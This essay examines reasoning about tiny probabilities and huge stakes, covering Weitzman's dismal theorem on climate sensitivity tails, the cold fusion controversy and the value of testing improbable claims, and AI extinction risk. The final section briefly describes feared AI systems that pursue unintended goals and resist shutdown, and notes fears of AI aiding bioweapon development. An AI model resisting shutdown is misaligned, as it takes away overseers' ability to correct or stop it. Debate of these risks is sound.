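Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. The IPCC could not exclude values substantially above 4.5°C.

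The uncertainty is lopsided because of feedbacks. A doubling would cause only about 1.2°C of warming by itself, but warming also melts ice that reflects sunlight, which leads to more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further *g* degrees, the total is

$$1.2\times(1+g+g^2+\dots)=\frac{1.2}{1-g}$$

When *g* is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering *g* by 0.2 reduces it to 2°C, but raising *g* by 0.2 doubles it to 6°C. A symmetrical error in measuring the feedbacks therefore produces a long upper tail in the distribution of climate sensitivity.

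Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) looked at 22 studies cited by the IPCC. On average, they gave climate sensitivity a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C. Weitzman then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming might release from thawing soils, using an estimate that this would add 0.067 to *g*. This raised the temperature with a 5% chance of being exceeded to 11.5°C. For the rest of the paper he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but he called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

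The shape of the tail matters a great deal. In the 2011 article, Weitzman compared two curves that both give a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity above | Heavy tail (Pareto distribution) | Thin tail (normal distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 1 in 3 billion |

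(The article gives 0.3% for the normal curve at 8°C, but the curve it describes yields 0.03%.) At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of about 20,000, even though they agree in the middle of the range, where most of the evidence lies.

### How an unknown variance makes a tail heavy

Weitzman's main argument, which does not depend on feedbacks, begins with a quantity that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose spread nobody knows exactly.

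Suppose the standard deviation has a 99% chance of being 1 and a 1% chance of being 3. If it is 1, an outcome more than five units below average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If it is 3, the probability is 4.8%. The overall probability is therefore about one in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the spread is larger than expected. The same arithmetic applies to the chance that a collider's safety argument is flawed.

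In Weitzman's model the uncertain quantity is the logarithm of future consumption, meaning what people have to live on after climate damage. It has a known mean and an unknown standard deviation *s*. There are *n* past observations, whose average squared distance from the mean is *v*. A common prior for an unknown spread is proportional to 1/*s*, because it gives the same answer whatever units one uses. To find the probability density of a new outcome at a distance *d* from the mean, we average over every possible *s*:

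$$\int_0^\infty \underbrace{\frac{1}{s}}_{\text{prior}}\times\underbrace{\frac{e^{-nv/2s^2}}{s^{n}}}_{\text{past data}}\times\underbrace{\frac{e^{-d^2/2s^2}}{s}}_{\text{new outcome}}\,ds\;\propto\;\left(1+\frac{d^2}{nv}\right)^{-(n+1)/2}$$

The result is a Student-t distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. It looks much like a bell curve near the centre but has heavy tails. The table shows the probability of an outcome at least three, five or ten standard deviations below the mean. The Student-t rows use the standard deviation estimated from the data.

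| What is known about the spread | 3 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly (normal) | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Estimated from 100 observations | 1 in 590 | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Estimated from 10 observations | 1 in 150 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1.3 million |

With 100 observations, uncertainty about the spread barely changes the probability of an outcome three standard deviations from the mean, but it makes an outcome ten standard deviations away millions of times more probable.

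### From a heavy tail to an infinite loss

Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. One common formula sets welfare at −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption. Each halving of consumption then does twice as much harm as the one before, so the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The expected loss depends on whether the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. With 10 observations, doubling the distance from the mean on the logarithmic scale divides the probability by about 1,000 when the distance is already large. A fall in consumption from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−20</sup> of today's level doubles the distance and multiplies the harm by 10 billion. The next doubling multiplies the harm by 10<sup>20</sup> and again divides the probability by only about 1,000. The sum never converges, so the expected loss is infinite.

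More data of the same kind do not change this. With 100 observations, each doubling of the distance divides the probability by about 10<sup>30</sup>. But the doubling that takes consumption from 10<sup>−40</sup> to 10<sup>−80</sup> of today's level multiplies the harm by 10<sup>40</sup>. However many observations there are, the harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. Only an exactly known spread would produce a normal tail, which is thin enough for the expected loss to be finite.

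In the general result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite for the same reason. This holds for any finite number of observations and for a family of priors, even when the distribution has a definite worst case, as long as nobody knows how bad that worst case is.

The expected loss becomes infinite because the calculation includes levels of consumption too low to have any practical meaning. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, and a 10<sup>−20</sup> fraction of it is a ten-thousandth of a cent for the whole world population. Everyone would be dead long before consumption fell that far. A realistic calculation therefore needs a cutoff, and the debate is largely about where to put it.

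### Weitzman's cap

Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption needed for survival and treated extinction as a finite loss. He based the size of that loss on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to reduce small risks of death. A typical estimate for one person is about 100 times annual consumption. Weitzman thought the figure for civilization should be much higher, but he did not know how much higher.

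Let *λ* be this value of survival, as a multiple of current consumption, and *p* the probability of extinction. With the −1/*C* formula and Weitzman's cap, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate the risk is

$$\frac{p\lambda}{1+p\lambda}$$

In Weitzman's example, *p* is 0.5% and *λ* is 1,000, which gives 83%. The answer would be 33% if *λ* were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000. The expected loss is no longer infinite, but the recommendation still depends heavily on *λ*, which nobody can measure.

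That sensitivity was Weitzman's point. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he wrote that the infinity in the theorem was a mathematical way of showing how far uncertainty about extremes could dominate an economic analysis. He did not think society should spend nearly all its income on preventing climate change, and he conceded that the worst outcomes would probably never happen. He wanted economists to stop presenting their estimates as precise and to study the extremes more closely, along with emergency ways of cooling the planet.

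### Nordhaus on the special assumptions

William Nordhaus, who built one of the most widely used economic models of climate change, gave the first detailed critique in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

One condition for an infinite expected loss is that welfare falls without limit as consumption nears zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that could wipe out humanity and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If welfare has no lower limit, we should pay even if the chance of impact were 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should. This objection defeats the claim that the expected loss is literally infinite,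 but it does not defeat Weitzman's capped version.

Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is heavy enough to make the expected loss infinite. He looked at declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. The distribution of declines did have a heavy tail, with an exponent of roughly 3, so a decline that leaves half as much output is about eight times rarer. With that exponent, the expected loss is infinite only if harm grows at least as fast as 1/*C*<sup>3</sup>, which implies more aversion to risk than people normally show. These data are only partly reassuring, because a country in crisis can trade with others or receive aid from them, which would not help if the whole world were in trouble.

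Nordhaus's other evidence was a 400,000-year ice-core record of temperature and carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two should overstate climate sensitivity. It therefore gives an upper limit on sensitivity, which he put at about 11°C. But a limit derived from past climates might not hold in a much warmer one. Weitzman replied that even a firm limit on temperature would not limit the harm, since nobody knows what 10°C of warming would do.

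Nordhaus had a stronger objection to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. If the studies are partly independent, together they should narrow the range, and averaging their 5% levels ignores this. Weitzman agreed in principle but answered that he would still be worried if the chance of such a high sensitivity were 2% instead of 5%.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case in which extreme outcomes outweigh all the others, but that economists should stay alert to the possibility.

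### Does the infinity survive a closer look?

Several critics replied that the theorem gives no guidance on policy. Even if the first extra dollar of future consumption has infinite value, they argued, it doesn't follow that we should give up everything, because further dollars have a finite value once the future is guaranteed some consumption. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers that almost any climate policy leaves some chance of catastrophe, and so can't guarantee that consumption.

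In Millner's extension, the probability density of very high warming *T* falls as 1/*T*<sup>2</sup>. The feedback formula implies this if errors in *g* follow a bell curve. Nordhaus's model makes consumption fall as 1/*T*<sup>2</sup> at high temperatures, so with the −1/*C* formula the harm grows as *T*<sup>2</sup>. Each extra degree therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. A policy could make the total finite only by making the probability density fall more steeply at high temperatures.

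The oceans warm slowly, and the time the climate takes to settle grows with the square of climate sensitivity. In a simple model that Millner describes, warming by any given date therefore has an upper limit even if climate sensitivity has none. This limit can keep the expected loss finite only if consumption stays above zero at every possible temperature. Millner points out that standard damage formulas keep consumption above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. But the limit on warming rises over time, and people could not survive unlimited warming.

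The prior is open to question too. Millner suggests an exponential prior for the spread as a reasonable alternative and says it would produce a thin tail. The tail would be thinner than a Student-t tail, but the expected loss would still be infinite, because for a bell curve with spread *s*, the expected value of 1/*C* is proportional to *e*<sup>*s*²/2</sup>, which grows much faster than an exponential prior shrinks. A firm upper limit on the spread would make the expected loss finite. Nordhaus adds that scientists learn about climate sensitivity largely from physical principles, so a model in which someone starts with almost no knowledge and learns from random samples may not fit.

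Millner concludes that only the objection to the welfare formula succeeds. If welfare at zero consumption is very low but finite, the expected loss is also finite. But in one such formula, changing one parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of extra future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Millner therefore concedes much of what Weitzman wanted, because someone still has to decide how bad a global catastrophe would be. Averaging people's preferences may not settle the question, since a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the result. The usual formulas also don't properly account for the fact that such a catastrophe would kill people as well as impoverish them.

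### Thin tails can justify action too

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared two distributions of warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but one has a thin tail and the other a heavy one. He assumed that 10°C of warming would destroy 91% of consumption, and he capped the value of extra consumption once warming passed a certain level. His formulas give the following expected values for an extra unit of future consumption, which would be worth 1 without warming.

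| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No cap | 13 | infinite |

If the cap applies at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it puts more probability on warming of 3 or 4°C and the cap removes most of the heavy tail's extra weight. Pindyck persuasively concludes that a significant chance of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions whatever shape the tail has.

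Pindyck also objected that climate change competes with other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. If twelve possible catastrophes each seemed worth 10% of world output to prevent, the total would be 120%. Weitzman had argued that climate change stands out, because asteroid surveys and the record of past impacts suggest that the chance of a giant impact is thousands of times lower than the 1% he gave for 20°C of warming. Pindyck accepted that extreme outcomes are central to climate policy. The shape of the tail should matter even to someone who cares only about warming above 10°C, which has a 4.1% chance under his heavy-tailed distribution and 0.7% under the thin-tailed one.

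### How the upper tail has changed

The IPCC's 2021 assessment kept the best estimate of climate sensitivity at 3°C but narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. Its very likely range was 2 to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end. The value that sensitivity has roughly a 5% chance of exceeding has therefore fallen from Weitzman's 7°C to about 5°C. Weitzman also calculated how gases released by warming would raise this value. Repeating that calculation from 5°C gives 6.9°C instead of 11.5°C. This greatly weakens his numerical case, but not the theorem, which requires only that the spread be uncertain.

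Recent papers mostly concern the middle of the range. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combine climate models with the temperature record and get an estimate centred on 3.00°C. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026), a statistical analysis of the historical record, puts the figure below 3°C. According to that paper, 165 years of data are few for a climate that takes centuries to settle. Estimates near 3°C leave the chance of 8 or 10°C largely uncertain, as Weitzman's two curves illustrate.

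Waiting for more evidence may not reduce the uncertainty enough. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simulated future measurements to study how quickly scientists could learn the true climate sensitivity. They may be able to estimate it precisely by the end of the century if it is low, but another 80 years of observations would not be enough for an efficient estimate if it is high. Uncertainty about the warming that occurs while carbon dioxide is still rising shrinks much faster, which helps with decisions about this century but less with judging the chance of extreme warming in the long run.

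With the asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers could wait a few weeks with almost no harm. Delay is more harmful with climate change because about 20% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 1,000 years, by the estimates Weitzman cites.

Policy analyses now often include uncertainty about climate sensitivity. *A tale of tails* (2011) adapted an economic model to allow thin, intermediate and heavy tails for both climate sensitivity and damage. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide are averages over thousands of simulations, which use a range of sensitivities based on the 2021 assessment. But the damage formula matters as much as the temperature. Weitzman complained that Nordhaus's model reduced world output by only 19% at 10°C of warming. Over two centuries, a loss of that size is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year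 instead of 2%. With damage that mild, even a heavy tail has little effect.

Analyses that assume thin tails have supported less spending. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies and found that limiting warming was generally worth less than 2% of consumption. Simulations can also miss the far tail, because an outcome with a probability of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 runs. If that outcome is extinction, eliminating the risk would be worth about 1% of consumption when *λ* is 1,000 and half of consumption when *λ* is 100,000.

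## Cold fusion: whether an improbable claim deserves investigation

A cheap source of energy that emitted no carbon dioxide would remove much of the danger of extreme warming. On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had found one. They said they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, in a tabletop device at room temperature. Most physicists rejected the claim within months, and no later evidence has changed their minds. Whether to keep testing it is a separate question, because a claim can be far too improbable to believe and still be worth testing.

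### What a test is worth

Information has value only when it could change a decision. If space agencies had been set on launching a mission to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4 whatever the telescopes found, further observations would have had no value to them.

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected value for an ideal reasoner who will use it. Suppose someone has to choose an action *a* and could first observe one of several possible results, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Let *V*(*a* | *E*ᵢ) be the expected value of the action given a particular result. Then

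$$\underbrace{\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_a V(a\mid E_i)}_{\text{look first, then choose}}\;\geq\;\underbrace{\max_a \sum_i P(E_i)\,V(a\mid E_i)}_{\text{choose now}}$$

To see why, let *b* be the best action for someone who chooses now. A person who looks first can still choose *b*, and will switch only if the result makes another action better. Looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing now, whatever the result, and so at least as good on average. The two are equally good on average only if *b* remains a best choice after every possible result.

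The theorem assumes that gathering the evidence uses no resources and does not affect the outcomes, and that the person will update by Bayes' rule. It also requires finite expected values, so it doesn't apply to Pascal's wager. People can do worse by looking, for example if they treat every alarm from the dam's sensor as proof that the dam is failing.

When evidence has a price, the gain has to exceed it. Suppose a test of cold fusion costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The discovery would be worth $10 trillion, and nobody would make it without the test. Assume for now that the test never gives a false positive. If *p* is the prior, the test is worth its price when

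$$p\times 0.5\times 10^{13}>10^{7},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>2\times10^{-6}$$

A prior probability above two in a million is enough to justify testing cold fusion. Spending $1 trillion on cold fusion power stations without any test would make sense only if the probability were above 10%, a threshold 50,000 times higher.

The test will almost certainly find nothing, and a null result would be only weak evidence against the effect. A null result has a 50% chance if the effect is real and a 100% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is one half and the odds halve. Someone who started at one in 100,000 would move to about one in 200,000, and a second test with an independent chance of success would still be worth funding, as would a third. After three null results the probability would be about one in 800,000, which is too low to justify another test.

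False positives need not raise the threshold much. Suppose the test wrongly reports an effect 1% of the time, and a $100 million follow-up can settle whether a positive result is real. At a prior near the threshold, nearly every positive result would be an error, as with Mrs Stewart's card guessing. But the follow-up adds only about $1 million to the expected cost, which raises the threshold from 2 to 2.2 in a million.

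### The 1989 claim

Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode, and the cell seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

Nuclei repel each other strongly, so at room temperature they should almost never get close enough to fuse. The missing radiation was a second problem. Producing one watt by ordinary deuterium fusion takes about 1.7 trillion reactions a second. Roughly half of them release a neutron, and that many neutrons would give anyone standing nearby a fatal dose within about an hour. For the claim to be true, fusion had to happen enormously faster than expected and without its usual products.

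On 1 May, five weeks after the announcement, physicists and chemists from the California Institute of Technology attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. One of them, Nathan Lewis, argued that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the heat measurements, that the metal might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few control experiments. Many other laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the result.

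Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that most of these attempts were not real replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published a full description of their method. All three are advocates of the field, and two belong to a US government-funded team studying it. They also cite a report that Fleischmann and Pons saw excess heat in only 10 to 20% of their electrodes, while a well-known failed replication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested just one.

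If cold fusion is real but shows up in only 10 to 20% of electrodes, one failed experiment multiplies the odds that it is real by only 0.8 to 0.9. Thirty independent failures, however, would cut those odds about 24-fold even at the 10% rate. Missing instructions cannot explain every negative result, since one team used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and still saw no fusion. In 1996, a French group that had set out to copy the original experiment exactly did report excess heat. But heat is weak evidence of fusion, because small measurement errors are easy to make and heat alone does not identify a nuclear reaction.

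A panel for the US Department of Energy reported in November 1989 that it had seen no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. Its co-chair Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless the report included a more cautious preamble. According to the preamble, believers could dismiss any failed experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons", which made the claims hard to disprove. The panel opposed a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments.

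Messinger and colleagues complain that the panel asked whether there was convincing evidence *for* the effect, when the high stakes meant it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence *against* it. That standard would be too generous. If believers can explain away every failure, there may never be convincing evidence against the effect, and the funding would never end. A better rule, and one close to the panel's advice, is to fund the next experiment only if the expected value of the information it provides exceeds its cost.

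### Two new searches

When the Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion a second time, in 2004, opinion was less one-sided than the field's reputation suggests: about a third of the 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies.

Google began funding a new search for cold fusion in 2015, which cost about $10 million and involved some 30 researchers at several institutions. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, said it had seemed "irresponsible to not take another look" when success could bring abundant energy. In 2019 the team reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. It had also been unable to create the conditions that believers consider most favourable, such as a high enough concentration of deuterium in the palladium.

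That second finding limits how much the first should change anyone's mind. If Google's experiments had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, their failure halves the odds that cold fusion is real. If the chance was only 10%, because the metal was never in the right state, the odds fall by only a tenth. The programme also produced some useful by-products, including heat-measuring instruments that work reliably under extreme conditions.

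In February 2023 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, announced $10 million for eight projects. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reports that the aim was to break the stalemate over cold fusion. The agency wanted at least one experiment that other laboratories could repeat on demand, or else good grounds for ruling the effect out. It gave priority to detecting neutrons and other nuclear products, which are harder to dismiss as an error than a little extra heat. According to ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025), MIT received $2 million, the largest award, to look for neutrons from metals stimulated by lasers. A University of Michigan team received $1.1 million to check claims of excess heat with an instrument sensitive to millionths of a watt.

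In January 2026, Messinger and colleagues still described a repeatable reference experiment as something the programme might achieve. The programme's main result so far came in July 2026, from a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Davis. It concerns fusion in metal struck by a beam of deuterium.

### What the beam experiments found

Firing a beam of deuterium at a metal target loaded with deuterium is an established way to produce fusion. The beam gives the nuclei enough energy to get close together and fuse. Berlinguette's group built a benchtop device that does this, the Thunderbird Reactor, and described it in *Nature* in August 2025. They fired the beam at one side of a palladium target and used an electrochemical cell to push extra deuterium in from the other. The preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, reports that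 the extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by 15%, give or take 2 percentage points.

The result does not confirm Fleischmann and Pons's claim, although some of the equipment resembles theirs. They said electrolysis alone could make nuclei fuse and give off useful heat. In the Thunderbird Reactor, the beam drives the fusion, and electrolysis only supplies more nuclei for it to hit. According to Nature Asia, the device produces about a billionth of a watt of fusion power for 15 watts of input. That is roughly 1,700 reactions a second, about a billion times too few for one watt. Adding nuclei to the target should modestly increase fusion whether or not cold fusion is real, so the likelihood ratio for the 1989 claim is close to 1.

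The Berkeley and Davis experiment is more surprising. The team fired deuterium at thin foils of palladium and titanium and gradually reduced the beam's energy. Theory predicts that the fusion rate should then drop very fast. Instead, it levelled off below about 2,000 electronvolts. In some samples, the rate was roughly 10<sup>18</sup> times the prediction for nuclei outside a metal, according to Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026). Because that prediction is so tiny, the rate is still far too low to provide energy, as Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* explains.

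The team suspects that electrons and defects in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. Konrad Czerski, a physicist in Poland whose group had seen a similar plateau earlier, instead attributes the plateau to deuterium fusing at ordinary thermal energies, which would be closer to what Fleischmann and Pons claimed. The two groups' results agree well for palladium but not for titanium.

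These experiments weaken one argument against cold fusion, that a metal could not make much difference to such a rare reaction. They give little support to the claim that cold fusion produces useful heat, because even the plateau begins at an energy about 80,000 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, and the beam has to supply that energy.

### The reputation trap

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), the philosopher Huw Price argues that scientists neglected cold fusion for a bad reason. Price co-wrote *Gatekeeping* and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He says cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap", becoming so disreputable that anyone who took it seriously risked their own reputation. On his account, journals and physicists then ignored new results because they believed cold fusion was pseudoscience, and they believed this because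 the replications of 1989 had failed. New evidence could not change their minds if nobody respectable would look at it.

Some of the hostility was deliberate. In *Nature* in 1990, the editor David Lindley wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" might have finished off cold fusion sooner. As examples of confident scientists, he cited Lord Kelvin, who was wrong about the age of the Earth, and Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed practical atomic energy as "moonshine".

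Price's argument relies on inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, compares an emergency room with a court. Doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be terrible. Courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price says that wasting some time and money on cold fusion would do little harm, while wrongly dismissing it could mean losing a generation of progress on clean energy. The same reasoning applies to warnings of catastrophe, and Price later applied it to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

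This is a sound argument about what to investigate, provided that high stakes lower only how probable a claim must be to deserve testing, and don't change how probable we think it is. It does not require anyone to think that cold fusion is likely. Price suggested that a 5% chance would uncontroversially deserve serious attention. His critics accepted the principle but thought the chance was much lower.

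Several critics also turned down evidence that seemed to take no effort to gather. They lived near Silicon Valley, and Price offered to introduce them to researchers there who were testing a cold fusion device, but none showed any interest. Good's theorem seems to count against them, but a visit takes time, and someone who doubts their own ability to spot a subtle measurement error might reasonably expect to learn little from it.

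### A dinner bet

Price's interest began in 2011, when a physicist friend joked on Facebook about how many laws of physics people were breaking in Italy. The OPERA experiment, at a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain, had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said he had a cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat, that produced commercially useful heat.

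Price and his friend disagreed about which claim was less improbable. The friend chose the neutrino claim, because respectable scientists had reported it and Rossi had a chequered past. Price thought Rossi's claim was more likely, because it required only a new way to release nuclear energy that everyone agrees exists, whereas faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn a basic principle of relativity. They bet a dinner on it and agreed to split the bill if both claims were false.

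OPERA's neutrinos travelled about 730 km from CERN and seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second before light would have. Pure chance would produce so large a discrepancy only about once in a billion trials, but a fault in the timing equipment was far more probable. In 2012 the team found a loose fibre-optic cable. The scientists' good reputation had made fraud unlikely, as Price's friend assumed, but reputable scientists can still have faulty equipment.

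Rossi seemed to do better for a while. Swedish and Italian physicists tested his device in 2013 and 2014 and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. In 2015 Price wrote that fraud and persistent error were looking less and less likely. A year-long trial of a larger reactor ended in 2016 with a very favorable report from its appointed assessor. But Rossi's backer, Industrial Heat, was not convinced and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, and they settled in 2017. Neither the documents that emerged in the case nor a demonstration that Price attended in Stockholm inspired confidence.

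By 2019 Price had conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty. He also lost bets with several critics, made at long odds, that Rossi or the company Brillouin Energy would have fairly convincing evidence within three years. Three physicists judged the bets, and all ruled against him.

Price remained hopeful. In 2022 he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that planned to sell cold fusion boilers in 2023. Early in 2026, he and his co-authors still described a working prototype as a future possibility.

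This record is a reason to distrust the way Price estimates probabilities, but it doesn't refute the case for testing, which needs only a small probability that cold fusion is real. He relies heavily on the number of qualified people who report excess heat, and asks how they could all be mistaken. They could all be wrong if they share a source of error, like the witnesses to a miracle. If 1,000 experiments tested for a nonexistent effect and 5% showed spurious heat, there would be 50 positive results to publish. The people who stay in a disreputable field for decades are also mostly those who believe in it.

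### How low should the bar be?

Scientists have limited time and money, so a test has to compete with other uses of them. If $10 million spent on solar cells would bring $100 million in expected benefits, the same money spent on a cold fusion test should promise at least as much. That raises the threshold probability in the example from 2 in a million to 20 in a million. In 2016 a *New Scientist* editorial proposed leaving cold fusion to private investors with "money to burn". But companies tend to keep their results secret, which makes errors harder to find.

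The poor record of fringe claims is another reason for doubt. Price often cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, whose finding that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers met with disbelief before it won them a Nobel Prize. The science writer Philip Ball instead groups cold fusion with claimed discoveries that turned out to be errors, such as polywater, a supposed new form of water. Price's own centre admitted in a funding application that "history offers far more examples of fringe proposals that were not vindicated". But even if only one such claim in 1,000 is true, that rate is still 500 times the threshold of two in a million. The poor record is therefore a much stronger reason not to believe a fringe claim than not to test it.

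However, the threshold is that low only because the example is so favourable. The table shows what happens under less generous assumptions.

| Assumption | Prior needed for a $10 million test |
|---|---|
| The original example | 2 in a million |
| The test has a 5% chance of detecting a real effect | 20 in a million |
| Someone else would make the discovery later, so the test gains only a tenth of its value | 20 in a million |
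| A real effect has only a 1% chance of providing useful energy | 200 in a million |
| All three changes together | 2% |

Each of these changes is plausible. Google's team could not create the conditions it wanted to test, and the effect in the metal foils seems to be real but useless for power. Together, the three changes make the threshold ten thousand times higher, not far below Price's 5%. People who agree that high stakes lower the probability needed to justify an investigation can therefore disagree about whether cold fusion is probable enough.

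A more general worry is that a large enough promised payoff would justify testing anything. The threshold falls in proportion to the payoff, so an inventor could win funding for a perpetual motion machine by promising more, as Pascal's mugger does. But the benefits of a new energy source are roughly limited by what people spend on energy and the damage that pollution does, whatever the inventor promises. With a payoff of $10 trillion and a prior of one in a billion, the example's test would be worth only $5,000, which might pay for an engineer to examine the machine for a few days. Cold fusion deserves a higher prior than perpetual motion because it does not require energy to come from nothing.

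Investigating a claim can also make it look more credible than it is. In 2021 Miura, a Japanese boiler maker, announced a partnership with Clean Planet and cited the entry of "a major US IT company" as a sign of growing interest in the field. The company was presumably Google, which had reported two years earlier that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. Price welcomes this reputational cover because it protects young researchers, but it can also mislead investors. Good's theorem leaves out this risk because it considers only one ideal reasoner, who would not mistake the decision to run a test for a positive result.

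Someone who thought cold fusion had a 5% chance of being real could justify repeating the example's test through 15 failures, at a total cost of $150 million. This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the first few failed because nobody knows how to prepare the palladium, later attempts with the same method would probably fail too, whether or not the effect exists. Believers are right that such failures would prove little, but that also means the repeat tests would not be worth paying for.

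## Human extinction caused by AI: whether the probability is tiny at all

Some AI researchers think that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. They worry mainly about systems that become far more capable than people, pursue goals nobody intended and resist attempts to shut them down. They also fear that AI will help people make biological weapons. Critics often call this reasoning a Pascal's mugging, in which enormous stakes make up for a negligible probability, as with a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward.

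The people giving the warning don't think the probability is negligible. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%. These figures are at least three times the highest probability that astronomers gave for an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4. They may be badly wrong, but if so, Hubinger and Hinton have misjudged the evidence rather than chosen to act on a tiny probability.

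### The total risk and one person's share

People who make the mugging charge often confuse the probability of the catastrophe with the probability that one person's or group's effort will prevent it. One person's chance of preventing it can be tiny even when the risk is large.

Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a $100 billion research programme would lower this to 4%. The programme consists of 100,000 grants of $1 million, which all contribute equally. Each grant then lowers the risk by

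$$\frac{0.05-0.04}{100{,}000}=10^{-7}$$

or one in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, without counting future generations.

A voter in a large national election might have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off on average, the total benefit is $30 billion, so the vote has an expected value to the country of about $3,000. Few people would call voting for this reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

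| | Chance that one contribution decides the outcome | Chance that all the contributions together decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A grant for AI safety | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| A vote | 1 in 10 million | almost certain |
| Five dollars for the mugger | 10<sup>−301</sup> | 10<sup>−301</sup> |

Yudkowsky has made the same point about money spent on preventing extinction. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a small chance of changing the outcome. He thinks the comparison with Pascal's wager fits only if the effort as a whole has a tiny chance of success.

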